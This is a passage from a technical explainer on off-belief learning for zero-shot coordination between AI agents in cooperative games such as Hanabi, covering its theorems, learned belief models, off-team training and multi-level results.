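If π0 ignores private information, the partner's factors are the same for every hand the player could be holding. Dividing by the total then removes them. For the green card from earlier, which has a 30% chance of being playable before the player considers her partner's motives, suppose that the partner gives this hint with probability q whatever the card's rank. The updated probability is

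0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7q) = 0.3.

The value of q does not matter, so π0 can be non-uniform as long as its actions don't depend on anything the other player cannot see. For example, if Alice turns the lamp on 90% of the time for both cats and dogs, Bob's belief stays at 50–50, just as it does under a uniform policy.

The same cancellation happens after any number of moves, even when those moves show a clear pattern. Suppose Alice and Bob have played many rounds, seeing the pet after each one, and Alice has lit the lamp for every cat and for no dog. A human Bob would soon learn what the lamp means. An agent whose base policy is random still treats the next signal as meaningless, because it attributes the whole record to chance. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* criticizes off-belief learning for discarding the conventions that partners form during play, along with the arbitrary ones they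 bring from training.

### A small leak in Hanabi

"Random play" needs a careful definition in Hanabi because a hint must match at least one card in the receiver's hand. The number of legal hints depends on how many different colours and ranks she holds, which her partner can see but she cannot. A policy that picks uniformly among legal hints therefore uses private information.

Two hands can each contain one green card but allow different numbers of hints. A hand with a green 1, three red 1s and a red 2 allows four hints: green, red, 1 and 2. A hand with five different colours and five different ranks allows all ten. A partner who picks a legal hint at random says "green" with probability 1/4 for the first hand and 1/10 for the second. After hearing "green", the receiver should therefore multiply the odds of the first hand relative to the second by 2.5, even though her partner meant nothing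 by the hint.

The effect on any one card is much smaller. If the green card is a 1, the hand is slightly more likely to repeat a rank, because 1s are the most common cards in the deck. On average, the partner then has slightly fewer legal hints to choose from, so a random partner is slightly more likely to choose "green". On the first move, this raises the average probability that the card is playable from 30% to about 30.6%. The increase is even smaller if the random partner might also have played a card.

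Random play has no leak if the partner first picks one of the receiver's five cards at random and then names its colour, as in the table of three beliefs in the first section. The chance of "green" then depends only on how many green cards are in the hand. It is 1/5 for one green card and 2/5 for two. The hint already shows the receiver that number, so the receiver learns nothing more from how likely the hint was. The same is true if the partner names the card's rank instead.

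Agents trained from a random base policy come close to grounded play. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* reports that their plays fail only 1.57 percentage points less often than literal information predicts. The leak and errors in training may each account for part of that difference.

### Four theorems

Hu and colleagues prove that for any base policy and any temperature above zero, the operator returns exactly one policy. This needs proof because the formula for π1 contains Q, which itself depends on π1. The proof uses backward induction. At the last move of the game, Q depends only on the rewards and on B₀, so the softmax rule gives one set of probabilities. At the move before, Q also depends on the policy for the last move, which is already determined. The same step repeats back to the start of the game. The proof requires a game with a maximum number of moves,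 t_max, and a base policy that gives every legal action a nonzero probability, since otherwise a player might face a history that π0 could never produce.

Self-play has no such starting point, because what Bob should believe when he sees the lamp depends on how Alice uses it, and how she should use it depends on what he will do. Both lamp codes are consistent solutions to this loop.

Another theorem is that a team playing π1 scores at least as much as a team playing π0, minus t_max × T/e, where e is about 2.718. The proof can start with a team that follows π0 throughout, then switch its last move to π1, then its last two moves, and so on. At each switch, all earlier moves come from π0 and all later ones from π1, as the counterfactual value assumes, so the counterfactual value is the true value. The best action is worth at least as much as π0's average choice, and the softmax rule falls only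 slightly short of the best action. In the cat-and-dog game, a team that moves uniformly at random averages −0.875, while the off-belief team earns about 5.

The term T/e is meant to cover the most that the softmax rule can lose on one move, but it is too small when there are more than two actions. If three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 and T = 1, the rule picks the best one 57.6% of the time, so it loses 0.424 on average, which is more than the T/e of 0.368. *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) proves a bound that holds, T times the natural logarithm of the number of actions. With this replacement, the guaranteed score is that of π0 minus t_max × T × ln(number of actions), and the rest of the argument still holds. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions, so the allowance per move rises from about 0.37T to about 3T. Both allowances approach 0 as T does, so the correction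 matters only at temperatures that are high relative to the game's rewards.

The operator can also take its own output as the next base policy. If repeating this reaches a policy that the operator returns unchanged, Hu and colleagues prove that this policy is an approximate equilibrium, meaning no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating alone. The paper again gives this amount as t_max × T/e, which needs the same correction. The assumption about the past is then true, because the base policy and the policy in use are the same.

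This leaves open whether the repetition converges and whether the equilibrium is good. In the cat-and-dog game, removing the wall is an equilibrium, even though both players would earn twice as much if they switched to the same code together. If Alice alone switches to the lamp, Bob bails out and she gets 0.5 instead of 5. If Bob alone starts guessing when he sees the lamp, nothing changes, because Alice never uses it.

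The last theorem is that, for any base policy that ignores private information, the operator returns an optimal grounded policy as T approaches 0. Under such a policy, each player always takes the best action given the grounded belief, expecting everyone to do the same afterwards. The proof combines backward induction with the cancellation above. Meta AI points out that many grounded policies are not optimal in this sense, such as a best response to a random partner.

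### What the designers still have to agree on

The policy is unique only for a given π0 and T. Two designers who use different base policies can get agents that fail to coordinate with each other, even though each designer's choices allow only one policy.

A small bias in the base policy can be enough to turn the lamp into a code. Suppose one designer's base policy always uses the lamp and turns it on for 60% of cats and 40% of dogs. When Bob sees the lamp on, he gives cat a 60% chance. He guesses cat, because that is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average and bailing out is worth only 0.5. For the same reason, he guesses dog when the lamp is off. Alice knows this, so she turns the lamp on for every cat and off for every dog, and the team earns 10. Another designer whose base policy leans the other way gets the opposite code, and the two designers' agents lose 10 whenever they play together.

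Zero-shot coordination allows designers to agree on a learning algorithm, and the base policy π0 is part of that algorithm. Meta AI calls π0 a "common-knowledge policy", meaning one that each agent can always assume the others follow. But Treutlein and colleagues' worry about shared scoring functions also applies here, because agreeing on an arbitrary π0 would amount to agreeing on a convention.

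Random play is a much less arbitrary choice. Designers don't have to agree on its details, since every base policy that ignores private information leads to the same grounded belief. One designer's base policy may turn the lamp on 90% of the time and another's 10%, and both designers' agents will still remove the wall. Choosing random play is close to the high-level idea that Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share.

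Temperature also has little effect in this game. Alice removes the wall at least 97% of the time at any temperature of 1 or below. It could matter more in games where many actions have nearly equal values. Replacing the softmax rule with one that always takes the best action would be riskier, because the designer would have to break ties some other way, such as by taking the first action on a list, and that could create a convention.

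Experiments are needed to show whether small differences of this kind harm trained agents. Wolski and colleagues varied programming details, such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, for other-play, the method that relabels the game during training. In the Yokai benchmark, agents from 11 working versions averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, so the details made no measurable difference. Wolski and colleagues did not test off-belief learning, where a change to π0 would affect what agents believe as well as how well they learn.

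Designers must also train their agents for the same game. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) object that zero-shot coordination methods treat the game as common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows the rules and rewards, knows that the others know them, and so on. They argue that this rarely holds in complex real settings, and they train agents on many games that each agent sees only in a slightly inaccurate form.

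### If Alice expects Bob to stay random

A level-1 Alice makes a different choice from the off-belief Alice because she expects Bob to move at random. A random Bob bails out, guesses cat or guesses dog with probability 1/3 each, even when he can see the pet. His turn is worth (0.5 + 10 − 10)/3, or about 0.17. Using the lamp therefore gives Alice 0.17 and removing the wall gives −4.83, so her best response is to bail out for 1.

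Level-1 Bob does better. He makes the same choices as the off-belief Bob, because Alice's past move is the only one that matters to him. He bails out when he sees the lamp and names the pet when the wall is gone. But he never gets to do either, because level-1 Alice ends the game first.

At level 2, Alice's choice depends on whether she expects only level-1 partners, as in the k-level model, or a mixture of lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy:

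| The Bob that Alice expects | Bail out | Use the lamp | Remove the wall | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 0 (random) | 1 | 0.17 | −4.83 | Bail out |
| Level 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 5 | Remove the wall |
| Half level 0, half level 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | Bail out |
| Off-belief Bob | 1 | 0.50 | 5 | Remove the wall |

With the equal mixture, Bob is too likely to guess at random even after seeing the pet, so showing it to him isn't worth losing 5. Level-2 Alice bails out again and the team still earns 1. If the hierarchy continues with equal weights, a level-3 Alice expects a random Bob only a third of the time. Removing the wall is then worth 1.72, so she does it.

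Hu and colleagues compare off-belief learning with a cognitive hierarchy but do not state the weights of the mixture, and a level-2 player's best choice depends on those weights. Removing the wall is better than bailing out only if fewer than about 41% of Bobs are random. At τ = 1.5, which Camerer and colleagues' data suggest for people, a level-2 player expects 40% to be random. Removing the wall is then worth 1.07, barely more than bailing out.

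The pure k-level hierarchy has a different problem at level 2. Level-2 Alice removes the wall, but level-2 Bob is a best response to a level-1 Alice who always bails out, so he expects never to have a turn and has no reason to prefer one move over another. If he picks at random, the level-2 team averages −4.83. If level-1 Alice sometimes makes random mistakes, Bob has a reason to learn to name the pet he sees, and the team earns 5. Off-belief learning avoids this problem because a random π0 exposes Bob to every kind of turn he might face.

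### Applying the operator again

The off-belief policy from one round can serve as the base policy for the next, which is how the method adds inferences one level at a time. In the cat-and-dog game, further levels change nothing when the calculation is exact. At any temperature above zero, Alice still uses the lamp occasionally, but she uses it equally often for cats and dogs because the game and the first base policy both treat the two animals alike. Bob's belief on seeing the lamp therefore stays at 50–50, so neither player's policy changes and the score remains 5 at every later level.

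The agents that Hu and colleagues trained nevertheless diverged at higher levels, because noise grew from one level to the next. Under the game's payoffs, Bob prefers guessing cat to bailing out once he thinks a cat is more than 52.5% likely, so a slight imbalance in Alice's rare uses of the lamp is enough to change his choice.

Suppose training leaves Alice with a slightly wrong estimate of the value of turning on the lamp, a little higher for cats than for dogs. Under the softmax rule, an error of 0.1 × T pushes Bob's belief that the animal is a cat past 52.5%. At T = 0.1, that is an error of 0.01 in a game where a correct guess earns 10. This error would not be detectable from the level-1 score, because Alice almost never turns on the lamp at that temperature.

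At level 2, Bob uses the imbalance and guesses cat when the lamp is on. Alice responds by turning it on for every cat, which earns 10, and she still removes the wall for dogs, which earns 5. The team now averages 7.5. At level 3, Bob can also learn from the lamp being off. A level-2 Alice loses less by leaving it off when she sees a dog than when she sees a cat, so on the rare occasions she does so, she has almost always seen a dog. Bob therefore guesses dog when the lamp is off, Alice leaves it off for dogs instead of removing the wall, and the team earns 10 for either pet.

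In another training run, the first error may lean towards dogs. The table compares two such runs at a low temperature, assuming that training adds no further errors:

| Level | Score within one run | Score between runs with opposite errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | −10 |

Lowering the temperature brings level 1 closer to the optimal grounded policy, but it also lets a smaller error start this process. More accurate beliefs remove one source of error, which is why *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses exact belief models with off-belief learning. However, exact beliefs about an imbalanced base policy still reproduce the imbalance, so the estimates of each action's value must also be accurate.

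## Training the policy with a learned belief model

The cat-and-dog game is small enough to solve by working backwards from the last move. Hanabi has far too many possible histories for that, so Hu and colleagues train a neural network by trial and error. The training must still treat past moves as if they came from π0 and future moves as if they will come from π1.

The network learns by Q-learning. It takes a player's action-observation history and predicts the total future reward for each action. Training moves each prediction closer to a target, which is the sum of the rewards that followed the action and the network's own estimate at that player's next turn.

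### The simple version and its waste

The most direct algorithm, which Hu and colleagues call Q-OBL, builds each training example as follows:

1. Choose a turn *t* and let everyone follow π0 until then.
2. Let the player whose turn it is try an action.
3. Let the partner reply with the current π1, and use the resulting rewards to form the target.
4. Update the network's estimate for turn *t* and for no other turn.

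Because π0 actually made the earlier moves, the hidden cards at turn *t* have the right probabilities. In a game small enough to keep a separate estimate for every history, this method converges to the off-belief policy as long as π0 gives every action a nonzero probability.

π1 needs good estimates for situations that arise in good play, but random players seldom reach those situations. By a rough calculation, two random Hanabi players lose their third life after about a dozen turns, while a well-played game lasts around 60. If four of 20 possible moves are sensible on each turn, random players make ten sensible moves in a row about once in ten million attempts.

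### Learning to predict one's own hand

The second algorithm, learned-belief OBL, uses π1 to play the training games and corrects for π0 not having played them. The correction requires a belief model, a network that samples a hand the player might be holding if π0 had made all the moves so far. The player's own hand is the only hidden information the program needs to build a complete Hanabi position.

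The design comes from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, who used it to help agents plan during a game. One part of the network condenses the player's history into a list of numbers. Another part uses that list to predict the oldest card in the hand, then the next oldest given the first, and so on up to the newest:

P(h₁, …, h₅ | τᵢ) = P(h₁ | τᵢ) × P(h₂ | τᵢ, h₁) × … × P(h₅ | τᵢ, h₁, …, h₄)

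There are 25 kinds of card, so the network makes five predictions with 25 options each instead of one prediction with up to 25⁵, or about 9.8 million. It can still learn how the cards depend on each other. For example, the deck has only one green 5, so if the network has predicted that card in the oldest position, it should assign a green 5 zero probability in every other position.

The belief model learns from a continuous stream of games played by a fixed π0. The simulator records each player's true hand, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those hands. New games keep replacing old ones, so the model has little opportunity to memorise them. The planning experiments in *Learned Belief Search* used 20 CPU cores and two GPUs for this step. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), which takes its Hanabi networks from earlier research, uses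 a belief model with about 7 million parameters, trained for a million steps with 4,800 games running in parallel.

When π0 is random, a program could count the unseen cards that fit the hints instead of using the network. Hu and colleagues used this counting as a benchmark in *Learned Belief Search*. For games played by a skilled policy, their belief model predicted the hidden cards much better than counting did, though not as well as an exact calculation, especially late in the game. Counting is no longer enough at the second level of off-belief learning, where π1 replaces the random policy. An exact calculation would then require working out what π1 would have done at every past turn for each hand the player might hold.

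The exact belief is the same for any π0 that ignores private information, but some provide better training data than others. A policy that discards on nearly every turn would give the model few hints to learn from. Hu and colleagues chose uniformly random moves because they produce varied games.

### One turn of training

Suppose Bob opens a training game by naming green, which marks Alice's second card. The card is a green 1, although Alice can't see that. She is trying out different moves and plays it. The program then does the following:

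1. In the real game, the card goes on the table and play passes to Bob. The real game continues only to supply more histories to train on.
2. The program takes Alice's history from just before her move and asks the belief model for a hand that fits it. This time, the sampled hand has a green 3 in second place and a blue 1 in fourth.
3. The program sets up a copy of the game with this hand and makes the same move there. Alice's history is the same in both games, so the move is available in both. The green 3 is not playable, so the team loses a life and the reward is 0.
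4. Bob replies in the copy, using the current π1. He sees the sampled hand and hints "1" to point out the blue card. The reward is again 0.
5. It is Alice's turn again in the copy. The network estimates that her best action is now worth, say, 17 further points. The target for playing the green card is therefore 0 + 0 + 17 = 17, and the program throws the copy away.

Hu and colleagues call the moves in the copy fictitious transitions. If r′ and r″ are the two fictitious rewards and τ′ is Alice's history at the end of step 5, the target is

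G′ = r′ + r″ + max_a Q(a | τ′).

Across many games that begin this way, about 30% of the sampled cards are 1s, so the network learns to value the play as one that succeeds 30% of the time. Ordinary Q-learning would instead use the real result, in which the card scored a point. If Bob tends to hint at playable cards, Alice's plays would usually succeed, and she would learn that "green" means "play this card".

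The same procedure teaches Alice to give useful hints. If she tells Bob that one of his cards is a 1, the copy keeps his real hand, because she can see it. Bob then follows π1 and plays the card, so the hint gets credit for the point.

The target uses the best action's value, so the Hanabi agents in effect train at a temperature of zero, a case the uniqueness theorem does not cover. When two actions are almost equally good, noise in training can determine which one an agent learns to choose.

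### Why a grounded belief is not enough as an input

Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning agents trained by self-play would still develop conventions if they were given the grounded belief as an extra input.

In the green-card example, Alice's extra input would be a 30% chance that her card is playable, but her training targets would come from real games. If Bob names green only when the card is playable, playing it succeeds every time, so the network learns to play when the input is 30% after this hint. It then uses the number as part of the signal rather than as a probability.

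Hiding Bob's choice of hint and showing Alice only the grounded belief would not stop the agents from forming a code either, because naming green and naming red lead to different grounded beliefs, which could serve as the code. Off-belief learning prevents this by changing the outcomes that the network learns from.

### What makes it practical

The network has a memory that it updates each turn as it processes a game. An ordinary Q-learning program stores finished games and recalculates all of a game's targets in one pass whenever it trains on that game. With off-belief learning, each turn has its own fictitious continuation, so one pass can't calculate all the targets. Hu and colleagues calculate each target during play and store it with the game. A stored target can become outdated as the network improves, but they found training fairly stable because new games arrive quickly. The program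 uses each game only four or five times on average before replacing it.

Replacing Alice's real hand with a sampled one also changes what Bob has seen since the game began. With an ordinary memory for Bob, the program would have to replay the game from the first move to recompute what he remembers.

Hu and colleagues solved this in *Learned Belief Search* with a memory that reads only public information, such as hints, discards and the cards on the table. A separate part of the network, with no memory, reads the current position, including the partner's hand. The program can then swap the hand without changing the memory. This split loses no information in Hanabi, because the public record and Alice's current hand determine everything Bob has seen. Any card that has left her hand is on the table or in the discard pile. In a task where information can't be split this way, the program would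 have to replay the game for each sample.

The original experiments ran 6,400 games at a time on 40 CPU cores. Two GPUs computed the moves, a third trained the policy, and one or two more ran the belief model. The belief model also needs training time, and too little can waste the effort spent on the policy. *Learned Belief Search* split 24 hours of training between the two and got the best results with about 18 hours on the policy and six on the belief model, though it tested planning during play rather than off-belief learning.

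Learned-belief OBL also requires a simulator that can start from any sampled state, give each player their observation of it and continue the game. Recorded games can supply histories, but they can't show what would have happened with a different hand. A robot in the physical world can't be reset to a sampled state. These requirements apply only to training, and the trained agent plays using only its policy network.

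The original code is public, and Forkel and colleagues have released a separate version called JAX-OBL. JAX-OBL keeps the original belief-model design but replaces Q-learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly. They trained level 1 for 10 billion time steps and each later level for 5 billion, starting from the weights of the level below. Training one two-player agent up to level 6 took more than 240 hours on a single Nvidia L40S GPU.

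### When the belief model meets unfamiliar games

The belief model learns from games that π0 plays, but during policy training it has to predict hands in games that π1 plays. The difference is greatest at level 1, where π0 plays randomly. Its games end early with scores close to zero, while π1 eventually scores about 20. The model must therefore predict hands late in long, successful games, although its training data includes almost none. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and later inputs covariate shift.

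The exact belief is still well defined in these games, since random players could have made the same moves by chance, but the network has not been trained on games like these. It may produce impossible hands, such as one with a red card where a hint has established a green one. *Learned Belief Search* had earlier found a mild form of this problem. When its planner simulated games to the end, the belief model failed to produce enough valid hands in 0.1% of games, compared with 0.0083% when the planner simulated only a few moves ahead.

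*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proposes two remedies, one that trains the belief model on a wider range of games and one that does the same for the policy.

### Off-team belief learning

Level 1 requires a belief model that interprets each hint as if a random player had given it. Training the model on the true hands from π1's games would instead teach it what a hint means when π1 gives it.

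Off-team belief learning uses π1 to create the situation and the random policy to supply the next move:

1. Let π1 play a real game, and stop just before one of Bob's turns.
2. Use the current belief model to sample a hand for Alice, as if all earlier moves had been random.
3. Set up a copy of the game with this hand, and let a random Bob make the next move.
4. Add his move to Alice's history, and train the belief model to predict the sampled hand from the longer history.
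5. Return to the real game, let π1 make the next move there, and repeat.

The belief is easy to get right at the start of the game, when it depends only on the deal. If the model is accurate up to one turn, its samples provide roughly correct training data for the next. Because the model learns from hands it sampled itself, both accuracy and errors can spread to later turns.

This also creates a circular dependence, since the belief model is trained on games from π1 and π1 is trained with the belief model. Cui and colleagues therefore train them together, along with the higher levels, and update the networks' copies of each other every 50 training steps. The belief model's games are split evenly between the new procedure and the ordinary one.

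They tested the method in a version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three, which makes random games even shorter and increases the mismatch. In one condition, the program sampled up to ten hands and rejected any that contradicted the public information. In a harsher condition, it sampled one hand and used it even if it was impossible, which corrupted part of the input to the network. The table gives average cross-play scores over five training runs:

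| Level | Ordinary, invalid hands rejected | Off-team, invalid hands rejected | Ordinary, invalid hands used | Off-team, invalid hands used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.17 | 21.05 | 16.71 | 21.15 |
| 2 | 22.92 | 23.41 | 21.24 | 23.48 |
| 3 | 23.05 | 23.76 | 22.53 | 23.83 |

In the harsher condition, the share of turns on which the ordinary belief model produced a valid hand fell to about 83% while level 1 was training. With off-team training, that share stayed above 99.5% in both conditions. Off-team training also reduced the difference between self-play and cross-play scores to less than 1% of the self-play score at every level, compared with as much as 4.4% for ordinary training.

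The largest gain from off-team training, 4.4 points at level 1, comes from a setting designed to expose the problem, and at that level a program could calculate the belief by counting cards. Rejecting impossible hands is easy in Hanabi and already prevents most of the damage. With that check in place, the gain is between 0.5 and 0.9 points. Off-team training is likely to matter more where no such check exists.

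### Training the policy with other partners

A policy can also face unfamiliar histories when it plays with a new partner. If it has only played with copies of itself, the partner's first unusual move may lead to a situation where the policy's estimates are poor.

Off-team off-belief learning pairs Alice with a different partner in the real training games. At each of her turns, the program samples a hand and sets up a copy of the game as before. In the copy, Bob replies using the policy that Alice is learning, regardless of which partner plays as Bob in the real game. The program updates the network only on Alice's turns.

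This partner affects which situations come up but not how Alice interprets her observations, because the hands are still sampled from the belief for the level below. With ordinary Q-learning, Alice would learn the partner's conventions.

Cui and colleagues first paired each level with itself and with the levels directly above and below it, in normal Hanabi with three lives. With ordinary training, the cross-play score peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. With the wider set of partners, the score was still rising at level 5, where it reached 24.24. Training the belief model on the same wider set of games raised the score to 24.30. The gains are small, since the maximum score is 25, but they suggest that ordinary agents were beginning to overfit to their own style of play.

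In a second test, half of the training games came from a set of only 3,200 recordings of a particular partner. One partner was "rank bot", an agent trained with other-play that mostly uses rank hints to mark playable cards. The other was a human proxy, an agent trained on records of human games. The score rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with rank bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with the human proxy. Both gains are less than twice the combined standard error, so they may be partly due to chance.

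The drop was clearer in games where the trained agent lost the team's last life, which fell by 25% with rank bot and 29% with the human proxy. But in most games where the team ran out of lives, the partner made the last mistake. Practice on recorded games can improve an agent's own choices without making its hints easier for the partner to understand. Collecting recordings of the partner also means this is no longer zero-shot coordination.

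Cui and colleagues describe both methods as heuristics that do not converge to exact solutions. Off-team belief learning also assumes that the policy one level below still behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations. This holds for a random policy, which behaves the same way everywhere, but higher levels use trained networks that may fail in such situations, as the belief model can.

### Belief models that adapt to the partner

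These remedies make the belief model more reliable, but its predictions are still based on the assumption that every partner follows the same policy. Other researchers have tried to infer the partner's actual conventions.

Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, trained one belief model on Hanabi games from several policies, then tested it on new partners. It predicted the hidden cards almost as accurately as a model trained on the new partner's own games. The researchers used one group of SAD agents, whose private conventions are highly incompatible, and one group of agents trained with other-play.

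They then trained a best response to six policies from one group and tested it with the remaining agents in that group. Giving it the belief model's internal state as an input raised its average score from 10.29 to 12.36 with SAD partners. With other-play partners, the score rose from 17.49 to 18.30, but this is weaker evidence because a difference that large could plausibly arise by chance (p ≈ 0.06). A belief model trained only on SAD games raised the score with other-play partners to 18.11.

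Muglich and colleagues object that an off-belief agent's success depends on how closely its partners resemble the one policy it assumes. Their own method can use conventions that off-belief learning ignores, but it needs a collection of trained partners to learn from, and it still scored only about half of the available points with unfamiliar SAD agents.

*A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* adjusts the belief model while the agent is playing, which lets the model adapt to a new policy. Cui and colleagues consider it the work most closely related to off-team belief learning, because both use the belief at one turn to train the belief at the next.

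A separate belief model can also be trained for tasks in which the partner can move out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), a separate part of the agent learns to predict the partner's future actions and position from what the agent has seen so far. When the view is blocked, the training targets spread the partner's position over several areas, so the agent does not learn to treat a hidden location as known. Unlike an off-belief agent, this agent tries to predict what its actual partner will do.

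## Stacking levels of off-belief learning

An agent trained from a random base policy learns nothing from its partner's choices. To let it learn from them, the designer applies off-belief learning again, with the trained policy as the new base policy. Hu and colleagues call each result a level:

1. Train a belief model on games played by the random policy π0.
2. Use that belief model to train π1, which is level 1.
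3. Train a new belief model on games played by π1. It samples the hands a player might be holding if level-1 agents had made every move so far.
4. Use the new belief model to train π2, which is level 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with π2 as the base policy to get level 3, and so on.

To save time, Hu and colleagues start each new belief model and policy from the network weights of the level below.

A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if level-1 agents had made them, but it expects everyone to follow level 2 from now on. Each further level therefore adds one step to the interpretation of past moves.

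### When a partner passes up a good move

Suppose Bob opens a game by telling Alice which one of her cards is a 4. Every 1 is playable on the first turn, so pointing out a 1 would have been more useful. Alice sees no 1s or 4s in Bob's hand, and by counting cards she calculates a 91% chance that she holds at least one 1.

A level-1 Alice stays at about 91%, because a random partner could easily have named 4 anyway. A level-2 Alice considers what a level-1 partner would have done. Say that such a partner names 4 in 40% of the deals where she has no 1s, but in only 1% of the deals where she has one. These two figures are invented for illustration. Her chance of holding a 1 is then

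0.91 × 0.01 / (0.91 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.40) ≈ 20%.

According to Hu and colleagues, when a partner avoids a move that looked good, a level-2 agent generally infers that the partner probably knows something that makes the move less good. In this example, Bob knows what is in Alice's hand.

A level-2 Bob expects Alice to take a missing hint as evidence that she has no 1, so if she does hold one, he has an extra reason to mention it. If he still doesn't, a level-3 Alice can be even more confident that she has none.

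Level-1 agents seem to lose points by missing this kind of inference. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* compares how often plays fail with how often they should fail given the hints and the visible cards. When level-1 agents played cards that no hint had marked, the plays failed 10 to 14 percentage points more often than predicted, probably because partners usually point out playable cards, so unmarked cards are less likely to be playable. Level-5 agents made such plays about a third as often, and those plays failed less often than predicted.

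### The original scores

Hu and colleagues trained four levels, with five runs per level for two players and ten runs per level for three players. In three-player cross-play, every player came from a different run.

| Level | Two players, self-play | Two players, cross-play | Three players, self-play | Three players, cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
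| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 23.19 | 22.85 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |

Newer versions have scored higher than these 2021 results. Forkel and colleagues reached cross-play scores of 24.30 with two players at level 6 and 24.47 with three players at level 4. For the original agents, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) gives the same two-player cross-play score at level 4 as before, 23.76.

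The self-play and cross-play scores are close at every level. Hu and colleagues also trained other-play agents with the same network design for comparison. With two players, they scored 24.14 in self-play, about the same as level 4, but only 21.77 in cross-play. With three players, they scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, so even level 1 did better with unfamiliar partners.

About four fifths of the cross-play gain between levels 1 and 4 comes from the step from level 1 to level 2. The two-player gain from level 3 to level 4 is only 0.08 points, about the size of its standard error. That standard error may be too small because, as Forkel and colleagues point out, the usual calculation treats all pairings as independent, although each agent appears in several.

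### How level 1 scores almost 21 without conventions

Although hints are too scarce to identify every card, level 1 averages almost 21 points because a player often doesn't need to know exactly what a card is.

Hu and colleagues checked what level-1 agents knew about each card when they played it. The agents knew both colour and rank for more than 60% of the cards. For about another 28%, they knew only the rank, but these cards were usually safe to play whatever their colour. For example, any 1 is safe at the start of the game. Later, if the red and green stacks have both reached 2, a card that must be a red or green 3 is also safe.

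Level-1 agents give hints so freely that they often run short of tokens, and then they can only play or discard. Late in the game, they sometimes gamble by playing one or two cards they know nothing about, because unused lives earn no points and a newly drawn card has a good chance of being useful by then. They stop when the team is down to its last life, because one more mistake would reduce the score to zero.

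These gambles rely only on the odds from counting cards, so a grounded policy can make them. Playing cards that the agent cannot identify is therefore evidence of a convention only if the plays succeed more often than card counting predicts.

### How a hint gains a second meaning

Identifying a card fully usually takes two hints, one for colour and one for rank. Hu and colleagues found that level-1 agents vary the order of these hints depending on the situation. They start with the hint that, based on public information alone, gives the partner the better chance of having a playable card.

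For example, suppose the red stack has reached 2 and the other stacks are empty. The other two red 1s and the other red 2 are in the discard pile. Alice has just drawn a red 3, and Bob wants her to play it. The table shows the probability she would assign to the card being playable after each hint. It assumes that the hint marks only this card, and it ignores the cards she can see in Bob's hand.

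| Stacks that have reached 2 | After "red" | After "3" | Level-1 Bob starts with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red only | 40% (two of five red cards) | 20% (two of ten 3s) | Red |
| Red, green and blue | 40% (two of five red cards) | 60% (six of ten 3s) | 3 |

Level-1 Bob doesn't intend the order as a signal, and level-1 Alice infers nothing from it. But Bob follows the order regularly, so the level-2 belief model learns it from level-1 games.

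Take the first row, where only the red stack has reached 2. Suppose that a level-1 Bob is three times as likely to name red when the card is a red 3 as when it is a red 4 or 5. After hearing "red", a level-2 Alice puts the chance that the card is playable at

0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 67%,

compared with 40% for a level-1 Alice. She is now more willing to play the card without waiting for a second hint, which can save the team a token.

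If Bob names red for a 4 or a 5, Alice may now play it and lose a life, so a level-2 Bob does this less often. If he is ten times as likely to name red for a 3 as for a 4 or a 5, a level-3 Alice who hears "red" is 87% sure that the card is playable. The ratios of three and ten are invented, but Hu and colleagues describe the same process. The belief model picks up the order of hints, the next level uses it, and later levels strengthen it and add subtler conventions.

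In the released agents, the share of plays made immediately after a colour hint marked the card rose from 18% at level 1 to 40% at level 5, according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. At level 1, these plays failed about as often as card counting predicts. At level 5, fewer than 1% failed, although card counting predicts 41%. The agents also needed fewer hints per card at level 5, where cards marked by exactly one hint made up 61% of plays, compared with 39% at level 1.

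Fukushima and colleagues found that the convention gap, which measures how much less often plays fail than predicted, grew at every level. Roughly speaking, the agents gradually adopted the rule that a colour hint marks a playable card.

### Why this differs from a self-play code

Hu and colleagues contrast this with self-play codes such as "red means play the second card". The message in such a code is unrelated to what the hint establishes, because the second card need not be red. The SAD agents often play cards without knowing their colour or rank, yet score well with their training partners.

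A self-play code starts with a chance bias in one training run, and both agents then reinforce that bias. Another run could just as easily settle on blue or on the fourth card.

In off-belief learning, the habit at level 1 comes from the stacks, the discard pile and the number of copies of each card, which are the same for every designer. The hint also keeps its grounded meaning, so a card marked as red is still red, and the convention only adds that it is probably playable. If two designers' agents agree at level 1, they can build level 2 from the same evidence.

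This argument is weaker when two hints are almost equally useful. If naming red would give Alice a 41% chance and naming 3 would give her a 40% chance, a small training error can decide which hint level 1 prefers. Higher levels can then turn that preference into a convention that another run doesn't share, as in the cat-and-dog game.

### How many levels to train

The theory doesn't give a best number of levels. A designer can choose one by training several runs and comparing their cross-play scores at each level. Self-play scores can be misleading because they may keep rising as agents develop habits that only their own partners understand.

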